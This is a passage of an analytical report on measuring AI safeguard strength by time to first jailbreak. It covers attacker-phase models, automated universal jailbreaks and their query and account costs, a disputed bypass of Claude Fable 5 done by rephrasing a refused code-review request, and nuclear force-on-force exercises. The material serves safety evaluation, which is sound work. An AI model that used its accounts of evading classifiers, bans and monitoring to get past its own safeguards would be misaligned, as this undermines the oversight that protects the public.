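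*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposes, based on these and similar experiments, that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are getting to know the system and rarely break in, and when they do, it is mostly luck. In the standard phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have exhausted the known methods and must invent new ones, so success becomes rare again.

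Within the standard phase, the middle of the three, the times between break-ins fitted an exponential distribution, as the constant-rate model predicts. This is the best experimental support for the model, but it comes from students attacking a computer system in the 1990s. It also concerns a series of break-ins partway through the attack, whereas the time to first break is counted from the first hour. The researchers formed the three-phase hypothesis from the data.

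If the hypothesis is even roughly right for AI safeguards, it matters a great deal which phase a test's hours fall in. In an invented example, a safeguard breaks at an average rate of once per 1,000 hours during each person's first ten hours, while they are learning, and once per 50 hours during the next 40. A bounty attracts 300 people who each stop after ten hours, and there is a 5% chance that none of them succeeds in their combined 3,000 hours. If none does, the organiser calculates an upper bound of one break per 1,000 hours and concludes that someone who works for 50 hours has at most a 5% chance of success, when the actual chance is about 56%.

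The time to the first break can also underestimate how long later attackers will need. A professional team already knows the standard methods and may use them to find a break within hours. If the developer then fixes the weaknesses those methods exploit, the next attacker starts in the innovative phase and may need far longer.

AISI's two times fit this scheme fairly well. Applying a public jailbreak is standard work, while developing a new one is innovative. On well-defended models, a skilled team probably now spends most of its hours in the innovative phase, where the Swedish experiments least support a constant rate.

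The intrusion model also gives reason to doubt that different people's hours can be added together. With a constant rate, 100 people working 30 hours each are equivalent to one person working 3,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that many small attacks are equivalent to one large one, and asked whether a system might fail only under an attack above a certain size. If a jailbreak took 100 hours of sustained work by one person, the person working 3,000 hours would find it in the first 4% of that time, but none of the 100 people would find it in their 30 hours.

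### How safes are rated

Locksmiths and insurers have long faced a similar measurement problem. UL, an American testing organisation, gives burglary-resistant safes ratings such as TL-15 and TL-30. The number is how many minutes the safe's door withstood an attack with specified hand and power tools. A TRTL rating adds cutting torches. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe, so rests and tool changes don't count. Success also has a fixed definition, such as opening the door or cutting a hole of a certain size.

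A TL-30 rating means that a safe lasts at least 30 minutes against the tools and testers used in the test. The result is censored by design, because the rating doesn't show how much longer the safe would last. A comparable label for an AI safeguard might read "100 hours, four professional jailbreakers, public techniques, no automation, one account each, biology questions", which would be far more informative than "100 hours" alone.

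AI safeguards differ from safes in two ways. First, people who test safes can list the tools that burglars use, because drills and torches change slowly. A new jailbreaking technique is itself a new tool, and finding one is often the main purpose of an AI test. Second, a bank can use a 30-minute rating to choose a safe that will hold until guards arrive. An AI developer can use the time to the first break in a similar way only if its monitoring detects the attacker, and the response may take days.

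The largest difference between a safe and an AI safeguard comes after the first break. If a burglar spends 40 minutes drilling into one safe, the next burglar still has to drill into the next one, though knowing where to drill may save time. Once someone finds a jailbreak, other people can often copy it without repeating the work.

### When the first break is expensive and the second is free

Littlewood and colleagues noted in 1993 that some weaknesses, once exploited, allow many more break-ins with little effort, so break-ins arrive in clusters. They restricted their measure to the first break for each weakness, which simplifies the mathematics but leaves out most of the harm.

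Suppose the first person to break a safeguard needs 200 hours and posts the jailbreak online, where 99 others copy it in ten minutes each. Together, the 100 people spend about 217 hours, an average of 2.2 hours per person. A developer who assumed that every attacker needed 200 hours would overstate the average effort about 90-fold.

AISI's ten-minute break reused a vulnerability that somebody had already found, perhaps on another system, and the ten minutes don't include the time spent finding it. So one of AISI's figures measures the time needed to apply an existing attack, and the other mostly measures the time needed to invent one. A developer needs both figures for the same safeguard. The time needed to invent an attack indicates how long the safeguard is likely to hold before anyone has a jailbreak, and the time needed to apply one indicates how much protection remains afterwards.

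Reusing a jailbreak isn't always easy, because some need a skilled operator and some stop working when the developer repairs the weakness. A first break can also be narrower than what an attacker needs. AISI's testers needed days to extend their jailbreak of Fable 5 from single exchanges to agent tasks. In such cases the time to the first break understates the effort a useful attack takes.

### Many people searching at once

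Most tests involve at most a few hundred people. After a release, far more may try to break the safeguard, mostly out of curiosity. If *k* people search independently at the same constant rate λ, the mean calendar time to the first break is

1 / (kλ).

If a safeguard takes an average of 1,000 hours of work to break, ten testers who each work 40 hours a week would need two and a half weeks on average. If 10,000 members of the public each spent six minutes a day on it, they would put in 1,000 hours a day and break it in one day on average. The safeguard is equally strong in both cases, but a developer who relied on the testers' time would expect it to last weeks after release instead of a day.

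The formula probably exaggerates the effect of a crowd, because people copy each other. If all 10,000 try the same 50 tricks from the same website, they cover little more than one careful person could. Littlewood and colleagues suspected that attackers might start with a small set of shared methods, then diverge once they had used those up and had to rely on imagination. They also asked whether attackers who deliberately divided up different approaches could do better than independent searchers. A forum where people post failures as well as successes would have some of that advantage.

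Short sessions also limit a crowd if the break needs sustained work. Ten thousand people who each spend six minutes a day may never get through the learning phase. But a crowd usually includes a few people who work much longer than the rest, and only one of them needs to find the break.

### When software does the searching

Hours of human work are a sensible measure of a safeguard's strength only if humans do most of the work. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5.

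Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. It is hard to say how many hours the automated attack took. The software ran without a person choosing each prompt, so another run could take very little human time. But AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help.

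The relevant figure depends on how many systems the attack will target. Suppose a team spends 1,500 hours developing an automated attack, then five hours adapting it to each new system. The first break takes 1,505 hours, but the average across ten systems is 155 hours each, and a criminal who buys the finished software needs only five hours per system. Littlewood and colleagues' definition of effort includes all of this work, even work done on a different system. Timing that starts when testers open a new model leaves out most of it.

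The price in dollars has the same weakness. AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, and AISI expects that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after repeated flags. To use invented figures, if each account survived 100 queries and cost $20, then 660,000 queries would require 6,600 accounts costing $132,000, compared with $330 for the queries themselves. That is more accounts than the pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent ones that Anthropic once banned. The supply of accounts could therefore limit an automated attacker more than labour or computing costs. Both companies have since developed countermeasures to this attack, so the published cost is out of date for their current systems.

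Which of two safeguards is stronger can also depend on whether people or software attack them, so an automated attack can reverse a ranking based on human hours. One safeguard might frustrate people but give software a clear signal about whether it is getting closer. A clever person might break another in an afternoon, but it blocks any account that sends thousands of similar prompts.

### What repeated tests can show

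These problems mostly affect attempts to use a time to draw conclusions about attackers. Comparing safeguards is easier, because if the same team attacks two systems with the same questions, access, tools and pass mark, many of its peculiarities affect both times equally. For example, a team that is three times as fast as a typical attacker should be about three times as fast on each system, so the ratio between its two times should still be about right.

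This kind of comparison doesn't need a constant break rate. Suppose six testers each attack an old safeguard and a new one, with half starting on the old and half on the new so that practice doesn't favour either. If the two were equally strong, the chance that all six would take longer on the new one would be 1 in 64. A tester who never breaks the new safeguard still counts as taking longer on it, as long as they worked on it for longer than they needed to break the old one. The result shows which safeguard is harder for these testers, but not how long either would last against anyone else.

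AISI's figures have some of this advantage because the same organisation produced them. They have helped show where companies' investment has made safeguards stronger and where it hasn't. If a developer learns that its biology safeguard takes five hours to break and its other safeguards take ten minutes, it knows what to work on next, even if both figures are off by a factor of three.

But the testers' skills can also improve between tests. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team responded with more sophisticated attacks. If testers become twice as fast, a safeguard that is twice as strong will take them just as long to break, and the developer will see no improvement. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours in AISI's tests may therefore understate how much the safeguards improved against someone whose skills had not changed. A team could correct for this by attacking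 a preserved copy of an old system each time it tests a new one. If testers now break the old system in half the time, the new result needs adjusting upwards. The repeat test would need new people or new questions, since anyone who remembered the original jailbreak could reuse it.

### What should accompany the first break?

The most useful addition to the time to the first break is a record of how long everyone else spent and whether they succeeded. Suppose ten people attack a safeguard separately. Three break it, after 7, 20 and 45 hours. The other seven stop without breaking it, three after 30 hours and four after 60. The time to the first break is 7 hours, but the other nine results contain most of what the organiser learned.

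The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method common in medical research, uses all ten testers. After the first two breaks, eight testers remain, so an estimated 80% would go 20 hours without success. Three then leave at 30 hours. One of the remaining five succeeds at 45 hours, which cuts the estimate by a fifth, to 64%. The organiser can report that about 36% of such testers would break the safeguard within 45 hours. Dividing three breaks by ten testers would give only 30%, because this counts the three who left at 30 hours as having tried and failed for the full 45. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that those who left early were as likely to succeed as those who stayed, which is doubtful if they left because they were stuck.

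CNAS recommends that the US government judge jailbreaks by how wide a range of requests they cover, whether they work in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce them. Test reports could give the same details alongside the time to the first break. The table adds the facts a reader would need to interpret that time.

| What to report | What could go wrong without it |
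|---|---|
| The pass mark, the topic and the version tested | Readers apply a time for biology questions to hacking, or to a system that has since changed |
| Each tester's hours, and the calendar time | Seven hours by one person looks like seven hours by ten |
| Public jailbreaks, inside information and earlier tools that testers used | A copied attack looks like a quick discovery |
| Queries, computing costs, accounts used and exemptions from bans | An automated attack looks almost free |
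| Times for the second and later breaks by different methods | One lucky find determines the whole result |
| The time someone else needs to use the finished jailbreak | A large cost for the finder looks like a large cost for every attacker |
| An interval, with the assumptions behind it | Seven hours looks like a precise measurement |

Publishing some of this information, such as the names of techniques that nearly worked, would help attackers. Total queries and hours are fairly safe to release. A developer can give the full record to a government institute or another outside reviewer and publish only the safer parts.

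## Have tests before release predicted what happened after it?

When a developer releases a model after a clean test, it is in effect forecasting that the public will not do what its testers failed to do. To check that forecast, we need to know how confident the test entitled the developer to be. Suppose testers spend *t* hours without a break, and people then spend *s* hours attacking the same safeguard after release. If the break rate is constant and every rate seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that the safeguard also survives those *s* hours is

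t / (t + s).

If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the model has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours of attack, but only a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. A developer with other good reasons to trust its design could justify better odds. But 5,000 curious people spending two hours each would add up to 10,000 hours, so a universal jailbreak soon after release wouldn't show that the test had gone wrong. Nobody counts the hours people spend attacking released models, so *s*, the number of hours of attack after release, is always a guess.

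The table sets out five tests whose results can be compared with something that came later.

| Test | Effort | What counted as a break | What came later | Who checked it | Had the system changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype Constitutional Classifiers, 2024 | About 4,720 hours | Answers to all ten questions | A universal jailbreak in the public demo | Anthropic | Yes |
| Public demo, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One jailbreak that clears eight levels | An automated universal jailbreak in February 2026 | AISI, with Anthropic's confirmation | Probably |
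| Redesigned classifiers, January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | Answers to most target questions | Possibly the same automated attack | Anthropic researchers | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 hours | Answers to every hacking request OpenAI supplied | No universal jailbreak in a July test | FAR.AI, a research nonprofit | Yes, several times |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Over 1,000 hours in the external bounty | Use of the model as if it had no safeguards | A disputed claim and a narrower bypass, both within days | Anthropic for both, and the US government for the second | Not until after both |

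### Three generations of classifier tests

Anthropic's prototype got through its bounty without a universal jailbreak, but entrants in the public demo then found one. This is weak evidence of a failed forecast, because the formula gives a 44% chance of a break during the demo even if nothing had changed. If the borderline universal jailbreak also counts, the chance that both breaks would fall in the demo is 19%, which is still unremarkable. The system had also changed by then, and the new version probably refused a much smaller share of ordinary traffic, which should have made it easier to break. Anthropic never released the prototype, so nobody can check the forecast about it.

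The demo showed that universal jailbreaks existed for that system. In further testing, Anthropic found that the first generation was vulnerable to two broad categories of attack. The demo's count of human hours did not indicate that an automated attack by UK AISI would later break the classifiers for about $330.

The redesigned classifiers did better in testing. Red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries, so this time the testers attacked something much closer to a product people would use. Anthropic describes the 1,700 hours of red teaming as cumulative, so they may cover more than one version.

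By the formula, a system that has gone 1,700 hours without being broken has an even chance of lasting another 1,700. It is unclear whether the redesigned system did. AISI identified the target of its automated attack by citing the first generation's record, so its result doesn't count as a break of the redesign. Zhu and colleagues later used the same attack to get past the classifiers on three protected Anthropic models, and those classifiers may have included the redesigned version.

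### GPT-5.5 after a failed test

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 started from the opposite result, because AISI had found a universal jailbreak for hacking before OpenAI updated the safeguards.

The later evidence comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested leading models for FAR.AI in July, using 1,000 jailbreaks that combined known techniques at random and another 500 assembled by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and hacking threats. None of the jailbreaks was universal against GPT-5.5.

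OpenAI's updates may have fixed the weakness AISI found, or six hours of expert work may be a harder test than 1,500 prepared attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adapt to the target's replies, and adapting is most of what a human expert does. AISI's record is also a reason to be cautious about clean results, since Davies and his colleagues had eventually broken every leading system they tested.

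### Claude Fable 5 from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders with some of the safeguards lifted. If Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

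Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that external bounty testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside red teams had also failed to find one for long agent tasks, although AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief test. Quartz (2026) reports a broader claim that the US government, AISI and others tested for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

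In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or software that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were absent. Anthropic thought preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible, and wanted to make any that remained slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before they were widely used.

Shortly after the release, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It argued that Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals without disabling the separate classifiers. It also found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, perhaps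 because Opus 4.8 had answered those requests, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and there is no record of an outside expert grading the answers. But the claim rested on selected screenshots, which can't show that a method works across most of a fixed set of requests, so it is poor evidence against the forecast that there was no universal jailbreak. The episode also shows that people use the word "jailbreak" loosely, since Pliny counted getting past a refusal as one and Anthropic did not.

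The next challenge came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, it told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

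A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving any details of the threat. In a statement that day, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

The government imposed export controls that evening, barring foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone less than four days after Fable 5 became public.

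### What Amazon's researchers had found

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounties and now runs Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security issues, but helped with a different request of a kind defenders make every day. Producing scripts to test the repairs took several more manual steps.

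Moussouris concluded that the model had behaved as a defender would want and that the controls were "misguided". Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Willison (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and she was publicly campaigning to have the controls lifted. Her account is the most detailed independent description of the paper, but it is one expert's reading, not a replication.

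Anthropic repeated parts of the work on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models.

If those results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no uplift. But they don't show that the safeguard worked, because Fable 5 was supposed to refuse at least some of these requests and the researchers got the help anyway. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and that this bypass only got answers to requests within that margin.

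That explanation fits the search for flaws better than it fits the exploit. After restoring access, Anthropic published a more detailed list of permitted and forbidden uses, in which it rated finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk and developing exploits as high-risk, a use Fable 5 should block. The company can reasonably argue that a demonstration any weak model could write adds no danger. But it published the list after the dispute, so neither the bounty hunters nor the government could have used it beforehand to agree on what would count as a serious failure.

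Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it includes no testing hours or pass mark. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had imposed the controls.

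The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### The forecast that nobody had tested

On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If that was true, the bounty's forecast was still correct on the day the controls ended, even though the model had been off the market for most of June because of a jailbreak.

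The government had acted on a different question, which was whether anyone could get the model to do something that threatened national security. A bounty that pays for universal jailbreaks doesn't test this. If someone had found the same narrow bypass as Amazon during the bounty, it wouldn't have counted as a universal jailbreak, and the headline result would have been the same.

| | Forecast from the bounty | What the government needed to know |
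|---|---|---|
| Event | One method unlocks a wide range of harmful help | Any bypass serious enough to justify intervention |
| Standard | Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak | No agreed standard |
| Tested before release? | Yes | No |
| Position on 30 June | No universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic | A bypass had already led to export controls |

The two sides also seem to have judged the bypass differently. Anthropic compared what the model had produced with what other models could do. One official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming because of the abilities they restrict, even if the model has not yet produced anything dangerous.

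A narrow bypass raises the chance that a wider one exists, because it shows that the testers missed something. The size of the increase depends on which requests the bypass lets through. If a developer blocks a wide band of harmless requests as well as the dangerous ones, most of the first failures will be in that band, and they are only weak evidence that dangerous requests can get through too. Anthropic made this band much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which supports its calmer reading.

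Officials also objected to how the company responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had tried to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing it as isolated. More testing could not have predicted this disagreement, because it depended on how quickly the two organisations could agree on what a finding meant. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that governments and developers had no common standard for judging this.

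### How much the forecast had been tested by then

By 30 June, public use had barely tested the bounty's forecast, because ordinary users had been able to attack Fable 5 for less than four days. If they spent 2,000 hours on it in that time, 1,000 clean hours would have justified only a 33% chance of survival, so survival would be mildly impressive. If they spent 200 hours, the chance would have been 83%, so survival would be largely expected.

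AISI's jailbreak for long agent tasks, which CNAS describes, also makes it harder to judge whether the forecast was right. Anthropic's statement of 30 June can still be true if the jailbreak covered too few tasks to meet Anthropic's definition of "universal", or if AISI finished the work after that date. Anyone relying on the words "no universal jailbreak" would need to know which explanation is correct.

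Other early findings were based on looser criteria. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The most effective attack on Fable 5 succeeded on 6.1% of requests, compared with 11.5% for the most effective on Opus 4.8. Three AI judges decided by majority vote which answers were harmful, and confirmed 702 from Fable 5. This is good evidence that Fable 5 had many individual weaknesses but resisted attack better than its predecessor. It doesn't contradict the bounty's result, because hundreds of separate successes don't have to include one method that works on most requests in an area.

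0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in AI models, claims that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on Fable 5. The company did the count itself, and the jailbreaks are not necessarily universal. If the claim is right, people may have had working jailbreaks before the model was released, so the public would not have had to start its search from scratch.

### Tests and changes since July

Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier. None of their 1,500 jailbreaks was universal by their standard of 75% success in a single area. That standard is easier for a jailbreak to meet than Anthropic's definition, so it is more reassuring that none did.

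Unlike most bounties, their design also provides evidence that the test can find a weak safeguard. Of the random jailbreaks, 63 were universal on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts chose the combinations, 385 and 231 were universal, respectively. Incompetent testers are therefore an unlikely explanation when the same attacks fail on Fable 5, though nobody can rule that out for an unclaimed bounty.

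Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts still means, at 95% confidence, that up to about 0.3% of such jailbreaks could be universal. The researchers' techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if their attempts were a fair sample, as many as 300,000 universal combinations could remain. The attacks they left out may also matter more than those they included. In the June study of automated attacks, methods that adapted to the model's replies produced most of the successes, while fixed disguises almost always failed.

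In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000, if one exists, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI warns that these figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find in this way, not what someone would pay for one. The $14,000 is less than half the budget that Clymer and colleagues' novice might have. It is a lower bound, so the true cost could far exceed that budget, but the test doesn't establish that it does.

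Anthropic has meanwhile kept changing the models and safeguards that attackers face. On 7 August it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that requests about biology now go to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and lets the model's users search for software flaws but not develop exploits for them.

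Much of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June would therefore be permitted in Fable 5.1. Moussouris had argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier could block the specific technique, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests, and the September policy moved closer to her position. Because the definition of a bypass changed between June and September, a count of bypasses would show an improvement even if the safeguards had become no harder to get past.

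The newer model also had less outside testing in one respect. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI tested Mythos 5 but did not get early access to Mythos 5.1. Before Fable 5's release, AISI came closer to a universal jailbreak of it than any other tester Anthropic mentioned, so Mythos 5.1 went without the early tester most likely to produce unfavorable results.

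### Breaks that nobody reports

An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak has a strong reason to keep it secret. If three people independently found one in the two months after a release, and each had a 20% chance of publishing it or getting caught, there would be a 51% chance that the public record showed no universal jailbreak.

Well-meaning people may also stay silent because reporting is difficult. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, he says companies dispute how serious FAR.AI's findings are and don't guarantee that they will act on them. Independent researchers can expect less attention than FAR.AI gets.

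Developers can search their own records for signs that someone has got past their safeguards. After Pliny's claim, Anthropic reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had done so to produce dangerous content. Such a review can find only what the company's monitoring can detect, and a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may get past the monitoring too. Anthropic keeps traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, which helps it investigate a jailbreak it learns about quickly. If it learns in September about a jailbreak that attackers used in July, most of the evidence will be gone.

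### Repairs that change the forecast's subject

Developers rightly repair the weaknesses they hear about, but each repair makes it harder to tell whether the original forecast was correct. The exact version of Fable 5 that Anthropic launched was public only from 9 to 12 June. If someone finds a universal jailbreak in August, it may depend on the loosened biology safeguards, which were never tested in the bounty, and if nobody finds one, the new classifier may be the reason.

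Developers could check the first possibility by trying the August jailbreak on a preserved copy of the June system. The second is harder to check because there is no jailbreak to try. A developer with a weak safeguard could still have a spotless record if it repairs every weakness within a day and hears about each one before attackers make much use of it.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Frauds and break-ins are common enough that a failed safeguard might show up in the number of victims, but attempts at mass murder with biological weapons are very rare, and most would fail with or without a model's help.

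Suppose two groups a year attempt such an attack, and each has a 1% chance of success if a model's safeguard works and a 5% chance if it is broken. The probability of a year without a disaster is 98% with a working safeguard and 90% with a broken one. Someone who initially thought the safeguard was equally likely to be working or broken should be 52% confident that it works after one year without a disaster. To become 95% confident on this evidence alone, they would need about 36 such years, but developers now replace their leading models within months.

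## What have nuclear security exercises shown about mock attackers?

Nuclear plant operators also have to defend against attacks so rare that a year without one is little evidence that their defenses work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial plants, has therefore staged mock attacks on plants since 1991. In these force-on-force exercises, a team playing terrorists tries to get past a plant's guards and simulate destroying enough equipment to release radiation. The exercises have a much longer record than AI red teaming, and auditors have documented many of their failures.

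### How an exercise works

Each exercise is based on the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers a site must be able to defend against. It covers their number, training, weapons, equipment and tactics. The details are secret, but the public version describes several well-trained and dedicated people with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that a proposed revision assumed attackers who were willing to kill or die and knew which targets to choose. The final version, adopted in 2007, also allowed for several teams attacking from different directions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

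The attackers try to disable all of a target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how the agency ran exercises in 2025. Inspectors toured the site, rehearsed attacks on a model of it and wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attacking team then carried out the scenarios. The plant kept its normal guards on duty and used a second force for the exercise. Electronic equipment stood in for weapons, with lasers for bullets and sensors on each person to register hits. Controllers observed the participants. The NRC scored the result in one of four ways:

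- **Effective:** the guards carried out the site's approved protective strategy successfully.
- **Marginal:** they saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers reached part of it.
- **Ineffective:** they did not show that they could carry out the strategy effectively.
- **Indeterminate:** something went so wrong with the exercise that nobody could judge the outcome.

If an exercise reveals a serious weakness, the plant has to add temporary protection while it works on a permanent repair. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, describes one site where mock attackers entered the protected area in all three scenarios and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. The NRC required more equipment immediately and scheduled another inspection. The site passed that inspection after its owner, by its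 own account, spent $37 million over six months raising guard posts, demolishing buildings that gave attackers cover and placing more guards inside.

Mock attackers can find a weakness like this without resembling terrorists. Their resemblance to terrorists matters when the guards win and the NRC concludes that the guards would also beat real attackers.

### Recent results

The NRC carried out 18 inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. Each was supposed to include two exercises, but bad weather and a lapse in government funding led to three cancellations. Of the 33 exercises held, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year. All eight resulted in "green" findings, the mildest of four ratings, which means very low security significance.

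Plants did much worse in the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants and 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Edwin Lyman, a longstanding critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accepts that plants have improved greatly since then but estimates that 5–10% still fail each year. His estimate is close to the 2025 result, but the NRC counted no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024.

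The results are better evidence about the industry than about any one plant, because each site gets so few exercises. Even a site that would lose 78% of such attacks has about a 5% chance of winning two in a row, so two wins can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that a site would usually lose. Two wins are better evidence of a site's security than this calculation suggests, because it treats the scenarios as a random sample, while inspectors choose them to expose weaknesses.

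A 2005 law requires the exercises at least once every three years. Before 2004, the NRC visited each site about once every eight years. Since January 2026, it has run one exercise instead of two in each three-year cycle, and it also inspects one that the plant runs itself.

### How the NRC decided what to defend against

GAO examined how the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC's threat analysts studied terrorist attacks around the world and asked who had used each weapon, where, how often and against what kind of target. They had very little intelligence specific to nuclear plants. In January 2003, they sent a draft to the nuclear industry and other interested parties. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, objected to several parts of it.

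| Part of the threat | Industry's objection | Analysts' final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None in GAO's account | Within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Too large to be likely, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Reduced to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | One would cost $1–7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Several removed | Two more removed |
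| Violent insider | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by screening employees |
| Weight each attacker carries | None in GAO's account | Based on how much would slow an attacker down | Reduced |

NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO found that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed, and that having the same people assess the threat and hear the objections created an appearance of influence. It did not find that cost had determined the outcome. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further, telling a House subcommittee that GAO had documented "inappropriate influence".

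The commissioners' removal of two weapons is the hardest part for the NRC to defend. Its own analysts had reported that one had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and that the other was easy to get and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for the removal in their joint decision. In individual comments, one commissioner classed the two as weapons of an "enemy of the United States". Plants don't have to defend against such enemies under a rule that the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in 1967 with Cuba in mind. Another commissioner agreed that the threat had increased but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to deal with these weapons.

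No company can be expected to fight off an army, but a nuclear plant that can defeat the attackers its regulator considers reasonable may not be able to defeat real ones. The US Department of Energy used intelligence similar to that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when defining the threat to its own sites, but included weapons that the NRC left out. The Government Accountability Office warned that a plant's ability to defend itself was essentially limited to attacks that resembled the design basis threat, which does not include attacks from the air.

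The NRC later assigned other staff to collect industry feedback, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. But the industry still helps decide how hard the exercises are. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by NRC staff, describes a plan to limit how many features of the threat a single scenario can combine. The industry is developing the scoring method, which the staff will evaluate before adopting. The staff expect the limit to make scenarios more realistic, but acknowledge that people may think the exercises no longer test the full threat.

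### How staged assaults differ from real ones

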